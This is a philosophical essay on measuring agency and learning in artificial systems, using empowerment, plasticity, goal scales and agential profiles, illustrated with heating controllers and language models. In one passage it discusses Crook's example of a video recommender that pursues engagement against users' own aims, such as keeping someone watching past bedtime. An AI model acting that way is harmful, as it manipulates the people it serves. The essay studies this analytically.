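A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading just after the last action, I is mutual information, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence.

Take two buttons and two lamps. The red button lights the red lamp 90% of the time and the green lamp the other 10%. The green button does the reverse. If someone presses each button half the time, each lamp comes on half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the lamp. For anyone who sees the press, the only uncertainty left is whether the outcome flipped:

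H(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47

The press and the lamp therefore share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. No other mix of presses gives more, so the empowerment is 0.53 bits.

Now suppose that a system wants the red lamp. A learner that has found out what the buttons do gets it 90% of the time, and a system that presses at random gets it 50% of the time. Both have an empowerment of 0.53 bits, because the figure depends on the buttons and lamps, not on who presses, so learning in this example improves skill without extending reach. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, points out that even an agent driven by empowerment does not choose its actions with the probabilities that give the maximum.

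When actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings they can produce, according to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). To calculate it for the heating controllers, suppose the house is at 15°C, it is 5°C outside, and C's model of the house is right, so ten minutes of heating adds 0.6 degrees and the house loses 1% of the indoor-outdoor difference every ten minutes. Over twenty minutes, a controller can heat for both ten-minute steps, for one or for neither. A thermometer that shows tenths of a degree will then read 16.0, 15.4 or 14.8. With three possible readings, the controller's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

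Controllers A, B, C and D all have this much empowerment, because they have the same switch, boiler and thermometer. By this measure, a plain thermostat has as much reach as a device that designs its own experiments.

With a boiler half as strong, the readings are 15.4, 15.1 and 14.8, which is still 1.58 bits. But if the thermometer shows only whole degrees, the stronger boiler can produce a reading of 16 or 15 (one bit), while the weaker one can produce only 15 (zero bits). The owner could therefore raise a controller's empowerment by buying a better thermometer, even if the house got no warmer. Klyubin and colleagues accept results like this because they define what an agent does by what it perceives. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient will never know about that control without perceiving its effect.

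### What knowledge adds to reach

Klyubin and colleagues say that knowing the state of the environment could raise an agent's empowerment, which suggests that learning could raise it too. Suppose that each night somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the wires behind the two buttons. For a system with no information about last night's toss, either button is equally likely to light either lamp, so its empowerment is zero. A system that has pressed the buttons often enough to work out today's wiring has an empowerment of 0.53 bits.

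If the measure accounts for what a system knows, learning does extend the system's reach, though never beyond what its available actions allow. Whether to prefer this version depends on what "within reach" means. Someone locked in a room with a key under the rug has the means to leave but may not know it. The original measure ignores that knowledge, so the version that includes it is closer to what most people mean by being able to do something.

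Both versions count outcomes that nobody could want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves, and a robot that decides which of two control panels works. One panel has seven switches that don't help with any of the goals. At each move the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes eight options, so three moves give 9 bits. On the other panel, the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or reach none of them, which makes 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the useless panel. Similarly, connecting C to seven indicator lights that it could sense would greatly increase C's empowerment without heating anything.

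Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which asks how likely a person would be to attain each goal on a list if they tried. It then combines the answers into a single score. The measure is meant for people whom a robot assists, but the same calculation makes sense for any system that can take on different goals. With the two buttons, it separates a system that knows how both work from one that merely has a useful habit:

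| | Presses at random | Always presses red | Knows both buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (2005) | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Success when the goal is red | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Success when the goal is green | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Sum of the two chances | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The habit scores the same as random pressing on the plain sum, because it loses on one goal what it gains on the other. It scores higher than random pressing in Heitzig and Potham's version, which raises each chance to a power above one before adding. With squares, the totals are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.62.

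This measure suits the claim of growth better than empowerment does. C can use its model of the house for any target temperature, so what it learns improves its chances on many goals at once. The same is true of D, which also has an advantage on windy days. B does well only while the factory formula suits the boiler. A does worst on goals with a deadline, because it cannot let the house cool overnight and warm it again by a set time.

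A measure of information cannot replace a measure of success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens, which they call goal revelation. In one case with two goals, the person gets the intended outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. The observer learns 0.9 bits on average. Swapping the outcomes for the two goals doesn't change that average, but it reduces the person's success rate from 90% to zero.

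Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with no useless outcomes and no swaps. Each had fifty states to choose from, and the best state by empowerment was also the best by goal revelation in only 57.8% of the environments.

### Plasticity and directed information

Influence also runs from the world to the system, which is what Abel and colleagues measure as plasticity in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. (Engineers who talk about a network's loss of plasticity mean that it has become worse at learning, which is a related but different matter.)

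Mutual information cannot show which way influence runs. If a device's presses always match a lamp, the lamp may be following the buttons or the device may be copying the lamp. Directed information uses the order of events to tell these apart. For n steps in which each action A comes just before an observation O, it is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n

This measure adds up, over all steps, how much the actions so far help predict the next observation beyond what earlier observations reveal. Plasticity uses the same formula with actions and observations swapped, and counts only the observations that came before each action.

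Abel and colleagues define empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to observations. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) describe how this differs from earlier versions. In the 2005 definition, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, and only the final observation counts. Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 version lets the agent react along the way. Abel and colleagues also let the analyst choose any stretch of time and any set of agents over which to take the maximum.

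Abel and colleagues say that their definition reduces to Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 definition when agents cannot react. Their proof, however, uses the information in all the readings, while the 2005 definition uses only the last. For example, if a lamp reliably shows only the latest press, two presses give one bit when only the last reading counts and two bits when both count. The proof fits a possible variant that Klyubin and colleagues had mentioned, which uses the whole series of readings.

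The choice of agents matters more. If the set contains only one agent, there is nothing left to maximise, and the measure becomes the influence of that agent's own varying choices. With the two buttons, a system that presses at random has 0.53 bits of empowerment in this sense. A learner that presses red three times in four has 0.41 bits, and one that has settled on red has none, because its press no longer varies. The learner's empowerment therefore falls to zero while its success rises from 50% to 90%.

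*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, called effective empowerment, which averages over the situations a language model agent meets under its own policy. The paper proposes it as a proxy for capability and says that higher empowerment translates into higher expected reward if rewards are uniformly distributed. The two-button example shows why that condition is needed. When only the red lamp brings a reward, the system with the highest effective empowerment presses at random and so misses some of the reward.

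### The mirror and some odd results

Abel and colleagues' first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. They define an environment just as they define an agent, except that it produces observations instead of actions. Swapping actions and observations turns one definition into the other, so the result follows almost immediately. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

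In this framework, both quantities depend on the environment as well as the system. An agent has no empowerment if its actions have no effect on its environment, however clever it is. This makes it harder to claim both that a system's agency grows and that this agency belongs to the system. A controller's empowerment may rise without any change in the controller, because the house has become easier to influence.

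A deterministic environment leaves every agent with zero plasticity. Suppose the two buttons never fail, but someone has wired them the wrong way round. A learner that wants the red lamp presses the red button, gets the green lamp, and presses the green button from then on. What it observed changed what it did in the ordinary sense, but its plasticity is zero because, with this wiring, the lamp could not have been different. If a coin toss had decided the wiring, the same learner doing the same things would have one bit of plasticity. The general definition takes the maximum over a set of environments, but that maximum is still zero if every environment in the set is deterministic. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead, because an agent that forgets may find even a deterministic world uncertain.

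Plasticity can also be high where there is nothing to learn. Lucas and Precup developed a method for finding the policy with the most plasticity and tested it on a grid with two rooms. The agent can move where it chooses in one room, but in the other every action sends it to a random square. It headed for the random room, where it always has something new to react to but nothing to get better at. Plasticity therefore does not measure how well the heating controllers learn. A thermostat that keeps switching in changeable weather may have more plasticity than controller C once C's estimates have settled.

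### The tension theorem

Directed information obeys a conservation law. The information that a stretch of actions shares with a stretch of observations, given what came before, is exactly the sum of the information flowing from actions to observations and the information flowing from observations to actions. A limit on the total therefore limits empowerment and plasticity together.

Abel and colleagues' tension theorem states this limit for a given agent in a given environment. For any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations, the agent's empowerment from those actions to those observations, plus its plasticity from the same observations to the same actions, cannot exceed the most information that either stretch could hold, whichever is smaller. A stretch of k actions with N options each can hold at most k × log₂ N bits, and the same formula applies to observations.

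For example, a red or green lamp comes on at random. A device then presses a red or green button, and the lamp of that colour comes on. The device takes one action with two options, so the limit is one bit.

- If the device always matches the first lamp, it has one bit of plasticity and no empowerment.
- If it presses at random, it has no plasticity and one bit of empowerment.
- If it matches the first lamp three times in four, it has 1 − H(0.25) = 0.19 bits of plasticity and 0.81 of empowerment.

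The example also shows a slip in the printed theorem, which defines the length of a stretch as its last step minus its first. The limit for a single action would then be zero, and all three devices would exceed it. Defining the length as the number of steps corrects this.

The matching device shows that the theorem does not require a system to give up influence in order to learn. The device controls the second lamp in the ordinary sense, because the other lamp would have come on if it had pressed the other button. Its empowerment is zero only because anyone who saw the first lamp could predict the press. Under the 2005 definition, which considers all the ways the device could have pressed, its empowerment is one bit.

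The theorem also applies only when both quantities cover the same actions and the same observations, so a system can learn what the buttons do in one period and use them in the next. Abel and colleagues note that agents may alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment. They describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the levers do nothing and the lights change at random, so the mouse can be influenced but has no influence. At the other end it controls the light completely but can learn nothing new from it. The mouse could learn at one end and then walk to the other.

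*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, describes a related limit with a more physical meaning. If a system is connected to the world only through an interface that carries at most b bits, the influence passing out and the influence passing in cannot add up to more than b. An engineer can relax this limit by widening the interface.

Csaky also proves that a system can identify a hidden fact perfectly with no empowerment, or have any amount of empowerment and learn nothing about the fact. C comes close to the first case when it keeps improving its estimates after the wire to the boiler is cut. A system can even predict an outcome perfectly without knowing the hidden fact, by forcing that outcome. For example, someone who paints a wall white can predict its colour without having seen what it was before.

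### Whether two numbers above zero make an agent

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. They leave a full analysis for later. Whether a system qualifies depends on which version of empowerment we use.

If we consider everything a system could do with its switch, Controller A passes the test. Its switching depends on the temperature, which varies with the weather, and the switch affects later temperatures. But Controller A is static software, so on this reading the test does not distinguish learning systems from static ones.

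If we consider only what a system's own policy does, A fails, but so does every controller that uses no random numbers, including C. Anyone who has the past readings and the program can work out the next switch, so the switching adds no information about the temperatures that follow. Lucas and Precup found a similar case in a world with two states. The policy with the most plasticity had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In one state, the agent's action determined where it would go next, but the agent always took the same action there.

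Suppose A's relay wears out and sometimes fails to close. Its switching still affects the temperature but is no longer fully predictable from the readings, so A's empowerment rises above zero. By this reading of the test, the worn thermostat is an agent, while a working C is not.

The version about what a system could do is therefore better. It is plausible as a necessary condition for agency, since a system that nothing can influence, or that can influence nothing, does not seem to be an agent. It is much less plausible as a sufficient condition, unless one accepts that thermostats are agents.

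Abel and colleagues mention a variant that comes closer to measuring what learning adds, because it tracks how much observations influence the system's choice of policy instead of its choice of action. If each setting of h and l, the two numbers in C's model of the house, counts as a separate policy, C scores above zero while it is still adjusting them. A and B score zero if each one's factory rule counts as a single policy. These scores depend on what someone decides to count as a policy, so the variant is as frame-dependent as other judgements about agency.

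### The scale of goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin proposed comparing agents by how far their goals extend in space and into the future, which these measures of information don't show. A system's "cognitive light cone" contains the events it can sense, model and try to affect. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains the events that a signal from a given point could reach. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is concerned with its immediate surroundings over a short time, while a person can work for a treaty that will take effect after she dies.

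Levin's measure gives little support to the claim of growth for the heating controllers. A's goal concerns one room now, while B's and C's goals concern the next morning. A weaker boiler makes C look further ahead, but its goal stays the same. D's test runs serve a more distant future, but D could make them from its first day because its makers built it that way. Static software can have goals on a much larger scale than any of the four. For example, a program might manage a reservoir by a fixed formula so that a city gets through a once-in-fifty-years drought.

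Goals can also grow when no individual learns. Levin applies his idea to living cells, which exchange electrical signals and together build much larger structures, such as organs. He describes cancer as cells losing this contact and returning to goals the size of a single cell. If he is right, connecting systems can enlarge their goals as much as teaching them can. The larger goal would then belong to the whole tissue rather than to any one cell, which again makes it hard to combine growth with ownership.

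### Profiles instead of a single size

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, replaces a single measure with a profile on eight dimensions, drawn from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI research:

- autonomy: starting actions without prompting
- goal-directedness: reliably bringing about particular results in varied conditions
- reflexivity: reflecting on its own preferences, goals and reasons
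- structural coherence: having parts that work together
- embodiment: having a physical body in an environment
- flexibility: behaving differently in different contexts
- learning: behaving differently because of experience
- temporal coherence: coordinating earlier actions with later ones

Crook's main example is a network trained by reinforcement learning to recommend videos and keep people watching. It rates highly on goal-directedness and structural coherence, and fairly highly on learning and flexibility. It rates lower on autonomy, because it acts only when a user prompts it, and on temporal coherence, because it has no lasting memory of its own. It rates very low on reflexivity and embodiment. Crook compares it with a bacterium, a human being and an industrial robot, and stresses that all the scores are rough estimates.

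Crook worries that users may not realise they are dealing with something whose aim conflicts with theirs. People tend to recognise agents by features such as a body and movement that starts by itself, which the recommender lacks. It can still be hard to deal with because it learns and pursues a goal, for instance when it keeps someone watching who had meant to go to bed. A single figure for agency would hide this combination of missing cues and the ability to learn and pursue a goal.

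Some profiles cannot be ranked without a rule for weighing the dimensions. We cannot say whether the recommender or the bacterium has more agency, for example, because each scores higher on at least one dimension. The heating controllers are easier to compare. B gets a little credit for learning under Crook's loose definition, because its starting time depends on last week's nights. C scores higher on learning, and D higher still. D also gains on autonomy because it starts tests that nobody asked for, but it stays close to zero on reflexivity because it examines only its model and never its goals. D's profile is larger than C's however the dimensions are weighed, because D scores at least as high on every one.

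C's score for learning is the same in April as it was in October, because C has learned a great deal about the house but is no better at learning. Its goal-directedness has gone up, because it now gets the house to 19°C by seven more reliably. If the manufacturer locked h and l in April, C's score for learning would drop to zero, but its goal-directedness would stay the same until somebody changed the boiler.

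## Capacities that would make learning a system's own

A leather shoe gradually molds to its owner's foot with wear. The change is lasting and improves the fit, but we would not say that the shoe has done anything, whereas a child who learns to tie the laces has. If learning systems are more like the shoe than the child, any agency that comes from their learning may belong to the people who arranged for them to learn.

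As Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe it in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, current AI is close to the shoe. Engineers and data scientists collect and filter the data, set a measure of success for each stage of training and decide when to start the next stage. In use, the finished model learns "essentially nothing". Dupoux and colleagues consider systems that adapt while in use a minor variation on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns a whole language while living in the world.

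A system would be closer to the child if it could distinguish the changes it causes from other changes, notice when its model is wrong, choose what to learn next, and re-describe what it has learned so that it can use it elsewhere, and if it had standards of its own.

### Telling its own effects from other changes

A system has this capacity if its information model separates the changes its actions cause from those that would have happened anyway. A system without it cannot learn from its mistakes because it cannot identify which were its own.

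Controller C, which learns how its house warms, has a little of this capacity. Its model has one term for the boiler, h·u, and another for heat lost to the outdoors. Suppose the owner lights a wood stove every morning when the boiler comes on, and each adds 0.3 degrees in ten minutes. C's estimate of h will settle at 0.6, which includes the stove's heat, and its predictions will be excellent while this routine continues. Then the owner goes away, leaving the heating on but the stove unlit. With 15°C indoors and 5°C outdoors, C starts the boiler at 5:30 to reach 19°C by 7:00, but the house doesn't get there until about 9:20.

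Controller D, which can run its own tests, could switch the boiler on at random times. The stove would sometimes be out, and D would then measure that the boiler adds only 0.3 degrees by itself. Random timing helps because it is unrelated to the owner's habits. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason.

The example also provides a test. An experimenter makes a second event happen whenever the system acts, then stops causing that event and checks whether the system correctly predicts what its action does alone. C fails, while D passes if it has run enough trials.

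Dupoux and colleagues say that systems that learn only by observation have trouble telling correlation from causation, and that intervening can uncover causal relations. A language model's first training is observation in this sense, and later reinforcement learning on tasks such as program repair gives it experience of the effects of its own actions. That experience may still be misleading. If someone else edits a file between two test runs, the model has to work out whose change fixed the fault. It could find out by undoing its own change and running the tests again. A model that did this without instructions would have a better claim to the capacity than one that only reported success.

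### Noticing that its model is wrong

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes learning as a system's capacity to detect a mismatch between what it expected and what it observed, and to revise the expectation. C does this every ten minutes, but it cannot detect that no values of h and l would make its model right.

Suppose half the days are windy and wind doubles the rate at which the house loses heat, so the right value of l is 0.01 on calm days and 0.02 on windy ones. If C adjusts slowly, l will settle at about 0.015. When the house is ten degrees warmer than the air outside, C predicts a loss of 0.15 degrees every ten minutes, but the real loss is 0.10 on calm days and 0.20 on windy ones. These errors average zero but never go away. C keeps making small adjustments to l, up and down, while D sorts the errors by weather and adds wind to its model.

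The capacity is to detect from one's own results when a model has the wrong form, not just the wrong settings. An experimenter can test for it by putting a system in surroundings that none of its possible settings fit. The system passes if it responds differently than it would to a wrong setting, for example by adding a variable or asking for help. The test needs a control with a good model and a faulty thermometer, which also produces errors that never go away. A system that rejected its model whenever errors persisted would reject the good model as well as the bad one. To tell the two cases apart, D has to find that its errors vary with the wind, since errors from the faulty thermometer vary with nothing D can measure.

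Children sometimes ask for help when they recognise that they don't understand something, and Dupoux and colleagues cite this as a case of uncertainty changing how someone learns. Language models are harder to assess. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, say that ChatGPT does not recognise its own failures and may repeat them, even though it can often find an error when asked. They add that developers now build self-evaluation into models designed for reasoning, so a user need not ask.

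Self-correction matters more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing fifty steps without an error, if errors are independent. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, its chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors is about 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, about 90%. Barandiaran and Almendros cite evidence that models are not much better at judging plans than at making them, which would limit what self-evaluation can add. Running a program's tests is more useful, because the result does not depend on the model's judgement.

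But correcting an answer is different from correcting the model that produced it. A frozen language model that corrects an arithmetic error may make the same error tomorrow, unless it saves a note that it can read later.

### Choosing what to learn next

C learns from whatever happens to it, so it gets no information about h in summer, when the boiler is off. A system chooses what to learn next if it picks among possible experiences according to what it would gain from them.

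D might have to choose between testing the boiler and testing how fast the house loses heat. Suppose h could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, with l at 0.01. If it is 15°C indoors and 5°C outdoors, the house would take seven to eleven ten-minute steps to reach 19°C, so D might start the boiler forty minutes too early or too late. Now suppose h is 0.6 and l could be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.011. The house would take nine steps at either extreme. D should therefore test the boiler, because a better estimate of l would not change when D turns the boiler on.

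An experimenter could test whether a system can choose well by offering it something it has mastered, something it could learn and something random. A good chooser spends its time on what it can learn and moves on when it stops improving. A system that only looks for large prediction errors stays with the random option forever, much as Lucas and Precup's agent stayed in the room where its actions had random results. Some researchers therefore reward learning progress instead, which is how fast the errors shrink.

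Dupoux and colleagues propose a component, System M, to make these choices. Their design has two ways of learning. System A learns from observation, as infants do when they get used to the sounds of their native language. System B learns from action, as toddlers do when they learn to walk. System M, the meta-controller, decides what each of them receives and when each of them learns. It doesn't process pictures or move limbs itself. It reads simple signals about the rest of the system, such as confidence, prediction error or low energy, and opens or closes the paths between the other parts. Its policy can be written

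π(aᵐ | sᵐ)

where sᵐ is the state of those signals and aᵐ is the change it makes to the system's own operation. Sleep is a natural example of such a change. The brain shuts out most of what the senses deliver and blocks most movement, while it replays memories and goes on learning from them.

In the proposal, the system does not learn this policy. Dupoux and colleagues suggest a fixed table of rules for when to explore, plan and act, which a process modelled on evolution would find. Each simulated agent starts life with settings φ that play the part of genes. They determine M and the first versions of A and B. During the agent's life,

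Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

A and B have a new subscript after each update, but M has none, because nothing that happens to the agent changes it. At the end of the agent's life, a fitness function scores the agent, and the process adjusts φ so that later agents score better. People write the fitness function and the environments, and everything else comes from the process. Each life gives only one data point, so finding a good φ might take millions of simulated lives.

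This is a blueprint, and Dupoux and colleagues say that in practice researchers, engineers and students do System M's job. Parts of the blueprint exist separately. Some programs select the examples with the least certain predictions for labeling, some replay the experiences they predicted worst, and others generate tasks at the edge of their current ability.

System M's choices may be its own even if its designers fixed its policy. Otherwise, babies would not choose where to look, since evolution gave them a preference for faces. Dupoux and colleagues also argue that a fixed M allows for acquired ways of learning, such as those that people pick up at school. As with Turing's complete rules, a policy that never changes can select different lessons as the system learns more. D's makers gave it a rule for choosing tests, but they did not choose this afternoon's test and could not have chosen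 it well without seeing last week's errors.

A few real systems already resemble system D. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments for a robot to run and uses the results to form new hypotheses. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger as its developers removed human input. Its own play determined which positions it learned from, but it could not decide to study something other than the game. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil note that people likewise still prescribe what the laboratories investigate.

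### Re-describing what it has learned

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that children rework what they have learned, a process she called representational redescription. According to Brook's *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, her hypothesis is that knowledge begins as an implicit part of a skill, and repeated re-description makes it more explicit and available for other uses.

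McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, recounts one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". A young child uses the phrase correctly for both. Later the child may say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", which is wrong but marks a distinction that the correct phrase leaves out. Later still, the child goes back to the correct phrase, now with a more explicit grasp of how the two meanings differ. Karmiloff-Smith held that success sets off this process, not failure, since the child was already speaking correctly before the process began.

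C works the other way round, because it changes only when its predictions are wrong. D comes closer because it can operate on the parts of its own model, but it does so to remove errors in the same job. If its predictions were perfect, nothing would cause D to rework those parts. D might learn a lot about wind and still be unable to use any of it to decide when to close the blinds.

In *Constraints on representational change* (1990), Karmiloff-Smith tested the idea with drawings. She asked 54 children between 4 and 11 to draw a house, and then a house that does not exist. She did the same with a man and an animal. Most children of this age can draw an ordinary house quickly, so the second request requires them to alter a procedure that already works.

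According to *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior*, the younger children mostly left things out or changed the size or shape of a part, for instance by drawing a house with no door or with oval windows. Children of 8 to 10 also moved parts around and added parts from other categories, as in a house with wings or a man with a horse's legs. To put wings on a house, a child has to apply something she learned about birds to a drawing of something else.

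Karmiloff-Smith attributed the younger children's limits to being able to run their drawing procedure only in a fixed order. Later work has weakened that explanation. *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility* reports that young children could make changes partway through when they drew a man with a beard or when the experimenter interrupted their drawing, and that their drawing order was less rigid than she had predicted. Picard and Vinter (2005), in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*, report that the ability to make such changes increases with age, but that the wording of the instructions affects the results. A 5-year-old who draws oval windows may be able to draw a house with wings but not have understood that the experimenter wanted one.

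Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied the idea to neural networks in "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993). A network of that time could learn a skill from examples, but what it learned was spread through its connections, and the network could not pick out one part and use it separately. They called this "knowledge in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system". One of their examples was McClelland's network, which had learned to predict which way a balance would tip. It went through much the same stages as children, but it finished where Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought a child's re-description would begin.

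In *Learning and Labeling*, Dennett (1993) agreed that the difference was important but thought that language might produce it. He imagined a toddler who keeps repeating "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" before understanding the words. The words become familiar objects that the child can recall away from the stove, compare with other words and eventually understand. He compared a label to a check mark on a shoebox, which keeps someone searching thousands of boxes for a key from looking in the same one twice. He suggested that a polar bear, though far more skilful with snow than we are, cannot consider snow in general because it has no words. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought it more plausible that re-description came first and made our use of language possible, and Dennett allowed that they might be right.

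If Dennett is right, an agent built on a language model has a head start because it can put what it learns into words. When the software in *Memento-Skills* rewrites a stored skill, for example, the model can read the new version, combine it with another skill or apply it to a different task. This is a reasonable example of knowledge the system can rework, whether or not it understands the words.

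Knowledge in the weights is less accessible. McClelland describes work with Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activity specified the weights of a network that played a game. Another network learned to turn the pattern for winning into a pattern for losing. After practising on some games, it could do the same for others. This resembles a request for a house that does not exist, since both require a deliberate change to a working skill. But Lampinen had set up the conversion, and McClelland wrote in 2021 that no existing architecture had captured people's ability to start the process themselves.

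Current language models can describe their own behaviour fluently, but these descriptions are by themselves weak evidence that the models have access to what is in their weights. A model could describe how language models usually behave because its training data described this, and it can find a mistake in its earlier answer by reading the answer, as anybody else could. A better test would train a model into a new habit, such as choosing even numbers whenever it has a choice, without ever naming the habit. The experimenter would then ask the model, with no examples in its context, what is unusual about its choices. A second model, given general information about the first but not the same training, would act as a control. If both gave the same answer, the first model's answer would not show that it had access to its own weights.

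Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's objection has therefore lost most of its force for knowledge that a current model has in its context or its notes. For knowledge in the weights, naming a habit is easier than reworking it, just as a child can say that houses have doors some time before she thinks of giving one wings. A report that passed the test would therefore only partly answer the objection for that kind of knowledge.

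### Norms that come from upkeep

The capacities so far concern how a system learns. A system might have all four and still only pursue a target that somebody else chose. The owner sets the target for C and D, and nothing in either controller makes 19°C better than 12°C.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde offered an influential account of where a standard of a system's own could come from. As Barandiaran and Almendros restate it, their 2009 definition of agency has three conditions:

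1. Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: the needs of this self-maintenance determine what is good or bad for the system.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system, guided by those norms, is the source of what it does to its surroundings.

Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It makes its own membrane and the chemicals it runs on. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it because of what each does to that process, whether or not anyone is watching. It also swims by its own effort, unlike a bacterium carried to the sugar by a current. When a nurse brings a patient lunch, the lunch is good for the patient, but the nurse is the one acting.

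The norms need not be biological. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a person's habits can form a network that sustains itself, because acting on a habit strengthens it. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher tries to get an argument right to be a good philosopher, which has little to do with staying alive.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models clearly fail the condition of individuality, because people build and maintain them and a model's activity does not produce the model. The models also fail the condition of normativity, since developers choose what training rewards and answering badly does not threaten a model's existence. Whether they meet the condition of interactional asymmetry is less clear. A bare model only responds to a prompt, but each word it writes affects what it writes next, and software that gives it tools and a memory can let it continue for a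 long time. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this partly meets the condition. They call such a model an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation without having purposes of its own.

A test for norms of this kind would identify what a system needs to keep existing and check whether the system acts to secure it. C and D both fail because neither does anything to keep itself working. But if D ran on a battery that charged only while the boiler was on, and had learned to run the boiler when the battery was low, it would pass, at least for the battery. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that keeping a battery charged falls far short of making one's own parts.

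Ordinary software raises the same difficulty. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2021) describes autonomic computing, a field IBM named in 2001 that aims to build systems that configure, tune, repair and protect themselves. A database that detects a failed component and recovers without help is helping to maintain itself. Its makers decided what counts as a failure, and it could do all this by following fixed rules. So if self-repair were enough for a system to have norms, some static software would have them, and C, which learns, would not.

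### Goals that change from within

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, approach the same three conditions differently. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and what they call agent determinism, in which the agent itself starts its actions. They want to explain how the last level could work without breaking physical laws.

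Their model has two levels with separate laws. The lower level contains continuous quantities, such as connection strengths in a network, that determine what certain functions do. The upper level contains an equation that those functions ought to satisfy. The difference between the two sides of the equation is an error, and the lower-level quantities change to reduce it.

Suppose function X doubles a number and function Y adds y to it, with y starting at 3. The equation requires that applying X and Y in either order give the same result. With an input of 5, applying Y first gives (5 + 3) × 2 = 16, and applying X first gives 5 × 2 + 3 = 13. The error is 3, and the lower level can remove it by reducing y to 0. The upper level then replaces the equation with one that requires X and Y to give equal results. X gives 10 and Y gives 5, so the lower level raises y to 5. The input stayed at 5 throughout;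 the system changed its behavior because its goal changed, and a law inside the system changed that goal.

In symbols, leaving out the variables that do not matter here, the two laws are

x(t + 1) = p(x(t), error under c(t))

c(t + 1) = P(c(t))

where x stands for the lower-level quantities, c for the choice of equation, p for the law that reduces the error, and P for the law that changes the equation. Ohmura and colleagues say that P corresponds to the "I". Without P, they argue, the upper level would only reflect the lower one and would have no influence of its own.

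The model shows how a change of goal can begin inside a physical system, but it does much less to show that the goal belongs to the system. A programmer could write P as a clock that alternates between the two equations every hour. The goal would then change from within, but on a schedule the programmer chose and for no reason to do with the system. Such a system would also switch its own goals without learning anything. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet fully clear how a system could determine "meaningful" goals internally.

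### Whose goals they are

Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out the route. Chai and Railton do not think agency requires this arrangement. People and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans, which helps them cope when circumstances change. D is somewhere in between, because it forms its own sub-goal of getting a better estimate of h, but only to serve a target that somebody gave it.

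One reply to Barandiaran and Almendros is that an outside origin does not make a goal any less a system's own. Evolution built into bacteria a tendency to swim towards sugar, and into people a tendency to get hungry, much as training builds tendencies into a network. Neither bacteria nor people chose these tendencies. If a goal had to originate within a system to be its own, bacteria and people would lack goals of their own, just as language models would.

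Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that their condition concerns what a goal does for the system now, wherever it came from. The bacterium needs sugar to go on existing, whereas a language model does not need to answer well to exist from one moment to the next. This difference is real, but an organism's goals are less closely tied to its upkeep than the example suggests. Suppose a mutation leaves a bacterium unable to digest sugar but still swimming towards it. The swimming no longer helps the bacterium, and only its ancestry explains why it swims. Dupoux and colleagues note that animals in general pursue stand-ins for reproductive success, such as exploration and play, and that these can lead to addiction or self-harm. An addict's craving is hers even though it is destroying her, so a goal can be a creature's own without serving its upkeep.

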